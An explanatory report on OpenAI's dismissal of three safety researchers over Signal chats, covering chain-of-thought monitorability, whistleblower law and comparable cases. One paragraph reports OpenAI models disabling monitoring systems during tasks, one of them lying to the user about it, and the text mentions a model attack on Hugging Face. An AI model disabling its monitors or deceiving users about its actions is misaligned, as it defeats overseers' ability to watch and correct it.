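The three had been trying to preserve monitorability, people's ability to follow what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on the subject before they joined OpenAI, and Wang was a co-author. In the summer of 2026, some AI company staff were discussing efforts to build models that reason for longer but write down fewer steps, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story syndicated in Hindustan Times. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal urging companies not to adopt such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

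Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal by August. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the proposal with him.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt also worked on the investigation. Korbak argued inside the company that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak and Greenblatt communicated through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

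On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he also worried about starting a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically.

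About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October and reports that, a few weeks earlier, the authorities had arrested a man accused of bugging an OpenAI meeting room. The company therefore had some reason to worry about protecting its secrets.

### Two accounts of the dismissals

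Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking.

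Wang heard a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She says her phone combined the executive's inbox with her own, and that she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

OpenAI said publicly on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It denied that the decision was related to safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for raising them.

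| Question | The researchers | OpenAI | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the contact with Greenblatt proper? | Yes, it was part of their work | It had not approved the use of Signal, which was one reason among several | What the deleted messages said |
| Did they leak to The Information? | No; Greenblatt also denies being the source | It has not publicly identified the source | Who the source was |
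| Did they mishandle sensitive information? | No | Yes | What information, and which rules they broke |
| Why did it fire Wang? | It told her the reason was the executive's email | It had no problem with the access itself | What it objected to instead |
| Did their safety work play a part? | Yes | No | What the investigation found, and who made the decision |

OpenAI's explanation is weakest for Wang, because its spokeswoman appeared to withdraw the reason the company had given her. OpenAI may have objected to something Wang did with the email, but it hasn't said so. The evidence about the other two is harder to weigh. Korbak points out that disappearing messages are common in Silicon Valley, but they would worry anyone investigating a leak. Because the messages disappear, OpenAI and the researchers may both be unable to prove whether the chats were improper.

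OpenAI had also tolerated a lot of public criticism from these researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post Balesni wrote while still at the company, which put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. This makes it less likely that OpenAI fired them simply for speaking out. Still, managers could have become less tolerant after a summer of bad publicity, or they could have objected more to contact with outsiders than to public posts.

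Balesni has said that part of him wishes it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. That explanation would fit the public evidence about as well as deliberate retaliation does. OpenAI holds most of the evidence that could settle the question. It later referred to a "pattern of misconduct" but did not describe it.

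### What happened next

On 8 October the researchers published a letter asking OpenAI to keep its promise of embedded evaluators, preserve monitorability, and support open discussion with outside safety researchers. They also asked for clear rules on how employees could work with outside organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it.

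The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. That has not happened, since METR was one of the four evaluators that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. But Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with staff not on the approved list. Staff therefore have a clearer rule than Korbak and Balesni had, but it is far from the open dialogue that the letter requested.

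Korbak says former colleagues have told the three that they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a grievance, but the fear would be reasonable, because Korbak's job involved METR and that did not protect him, and employees who read about the case cannot tell what he should have done differently.

Later events also supported the researchers' concern about monitoring. OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems during a task. The Hans India reported that in one of them, Astra lied to the user about having done so. These cases have no bearing on whether the researchers broke the rules, but they suggest that the warnings deserved attention.

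### Whether SB 53 or OpenAI's policy protected them

California's SB 53 and OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy do not include private evaluators among the permitted recipients of a report, so neither specifically protects a conversation with METR or Redwood. Korbak's main protection was that OpenAI had told him to work with METR, but OpenAI could later decide he had exceeded those instructions.

The researchers also warned OpenAI internally. Under its policy, the company prefers employees to raise safety concerns in ordinary research discussions, which is roughly what Balesni says he did. If OpenAI fired him for that, it broke its own policy, though he probably couldn't enforce it in court.

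He might have a claim under SB 53. All three worked on safety or alignment, so they could at least argue that they were covered employees. They would also need to have reported a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A general warning that the industry was moving towards opaque designs would probably fail, but a warning that a particular model could attack other companies' systems and was becoming harder to monitor would have a better chance. Nobody has published the text of the internal warnings, so outsiders can't tell which kind they resembled.

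An employee with a qualifying report would then have to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. Balesni's case would be helped by how soon his dismissal followed his August proposal, but the leak investigation gives OpenAI another explanation. OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him even without the report, so it would have to show a court much of what it has withheld from the public. None of the three appears to have sued.

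The phone inspections could also discourage legally protected reports. OpenAI's policy lets employees contact a regulator without telling the company, but someone who did so on a personal phone might now worry about being asked to unlock it. Balesni says the investigators wanted to see his chats with Greenblatt. OpenAI could reassure its staff by promising never to look for messages to regulators or lawyers.

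### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which worked on keeping control of AI systems more capable than people. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

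Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* discusses the account Aschenbrenner gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2023, Aschenbrenner wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After he shared it with board members, the company gave him a formal warning. He said that when OpenAI fired him, it told him the memo was a major reason. OpenAI later said that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

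This case is uncomfortably similar to one in 2026. In both, a researcher took a safety or security concern as far as the board and shared material with outside researchers, and OpenAI then fired him over how he had handled the material. OpenAI may have a habit of retaliating. It could also be that people worried enough to approach the board are more likely to consult outsiders, and so to break confidentiality rules.

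Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly what he had done wrong. Outsiders could therefore judge whether the offence was serious, and many concluded that it wasn't. Mowshowitz suggests that this experience may have influenced how OpenAI handled the 2026 dismissals. If so, the company learned that it was safer to keep its accusations vague.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act might have helped Aschenbrenner had it been law, because it would cover reports of security lapses like the ones in his memo. But he would still have needed to show that the memo contributed to his dismissal and that the board members counted as people with authority to deal with the problem.

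### Resignations

Many employees have left without being fired. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024, including Aschenbrenner and Izmailov. Jan Leike, who resigned as co-lead of the superalignment team, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. His resignation publicised the problem, but OpenAI closed the team the same week.

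Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, days after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came out. He described the report as a shock and warned publicly that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. The warning spread widely and attracted lawmakers' attention. Soon afterwards, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both endorsed "pacing" the development of frontier AI.

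A resignation is persuasive partly because the employee gives up a job to make the point, and someone who has already left can't be fired. But former employees also lose access to internal information and usually remain bound by a confidentiality agreement. They can therefore say freely that the industry is dangerous, but would have more trouble saying which test a company skipped. Coxon's warning was mostly general, which may explain why it influenced the debate about the speed of AI development more than it exposed any particular failure at Anthropic.

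### Collective action

Employees can reduce their personal risk by acting together. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which asked the US government to slow the development of AI. Wang, who signed it, put the total at 1,386 signatures and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier companies.

Wang signed the petition and later lost her job, but her signature alone is unlikely to be the reason. More than a thousand others, a tenth of the staff, also signed. A company would find it very hard to dismiss that many people for signing a petition, and there have been no reports of mass dismissals.

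The petition's effect is hard to determine. Amodei used its language in the title of his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic paused some of its work in November. But the Hugging Face attack, METR's report and Coxon's resignation all came within about two months, and any of them might have led executives to act.

The most powerful collective action by AI company staff so far was in support of a chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, 95% of employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and he soon returned. Employees have a lot of power if nearly all of them threaten to leave. Safety campaigners have far less support, and many of their colleagues own equity that might lose value if the company slowed down.

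### Retaliation and rewards in other industries

The few cases at AI companies can't show how often employers retaliate, but corporate fraud has a longer record. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets.

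The study attributed 17% of the detections to employees, compared with 10% to auditors and 7% to the SEC. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee said they had been fired, had quit under pressure, or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. The 82% figure is alarming but based on few people. Even if the 17% applied to all 216 frauds, employees would have detected only about 37, and some of those employees stayed anonymous.

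Dyck and colleagues also found evidence that money encourages reporting. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the federal government can receive up to 30% of the money the government recovers. The government buys a lot of health care, so employees in that industry are more likely to qualify for a reward. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care also differs in other ways, such as heavier regulation, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

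Rewards would be harder to design for AI safety than for fraud against the government, because a dangerous test that harms nobody produces no money to share. California could offer a share of SB 53's penalties, but 30% of the $1 million maximum is $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked to remain free to criticise OpenAI. A fixed reward from a public fund could be larger, but officials would have to decide how much a warning about an accident that never happened was worth.

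The comparison has other limits. All of these frauds came to light before the SEC's reward programme existed, and some before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so legal protection was weaker. Fraud is also illegal by definition, while an AI researcher may be reporting a risk that is lawful and that experts disagree about. But AI researchers are in great demand and may find new jobs more easily than an accountant who exposed an employer. METR has since hired Greenblatt, although OpenAI's investigators had named him as the suspected leaker.

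### Reports that stay inside the company

Public cases are also a biased sample of what happens when employees raise concerns. If an engineer reports a missing test and the manager runs it the next day, neither has any reason to tell a journalist. If the manager ignores the report and the engineer gives up, the public doesn't hear about it either. Cases usually become public when the employee loses a job, resigns in protest or leaks information.

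Public disputes don't show how often a company fixes the safety concerns its employees raise. For example, employees at each of two companies might raise 200 concerns in a year, with one company fixing 180 of them and the other fixing 20. If three employees at each company ended up in a public dispute, newspapers would report three failures at both.

The corporate fraud study has the same limitation, because it includes only frauds that came to light. An employee who persuaded managers to stop a fraud early would not appear in it, and neither would one who stayed silent. The 82% figure therefore describes people whose reports became part of a public scandal. The risk to someone who raises an ordinary concern with a supervisor is probably much lower.

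According to ynet's *אחרי פרשות סוכני ה-AI*, The New York Times reported days before the October dismissals that OpenAI's leaders had ignored staff warnings about safety procedures. OpenAI denied taking risks lightly and said it had internal channels for reporting them. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the investigation into Altman's conduct, which ended in March 2024, gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew. These reports don't show what proportion of staff warnings OpenAI ignores.

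A survey of all staff could come closer to answering that question. AIWI found confusion and mistrust about internal channels in its interviews and anonymous survey, but it did not use a random sample. An outside body could ask every employee at a frontier company whether they had raised a safety concern in the past year, what the company did about it, and whether they suffered for it. It should also ask about concerns that employees kept to themselves, since no company's record of reports would include them.
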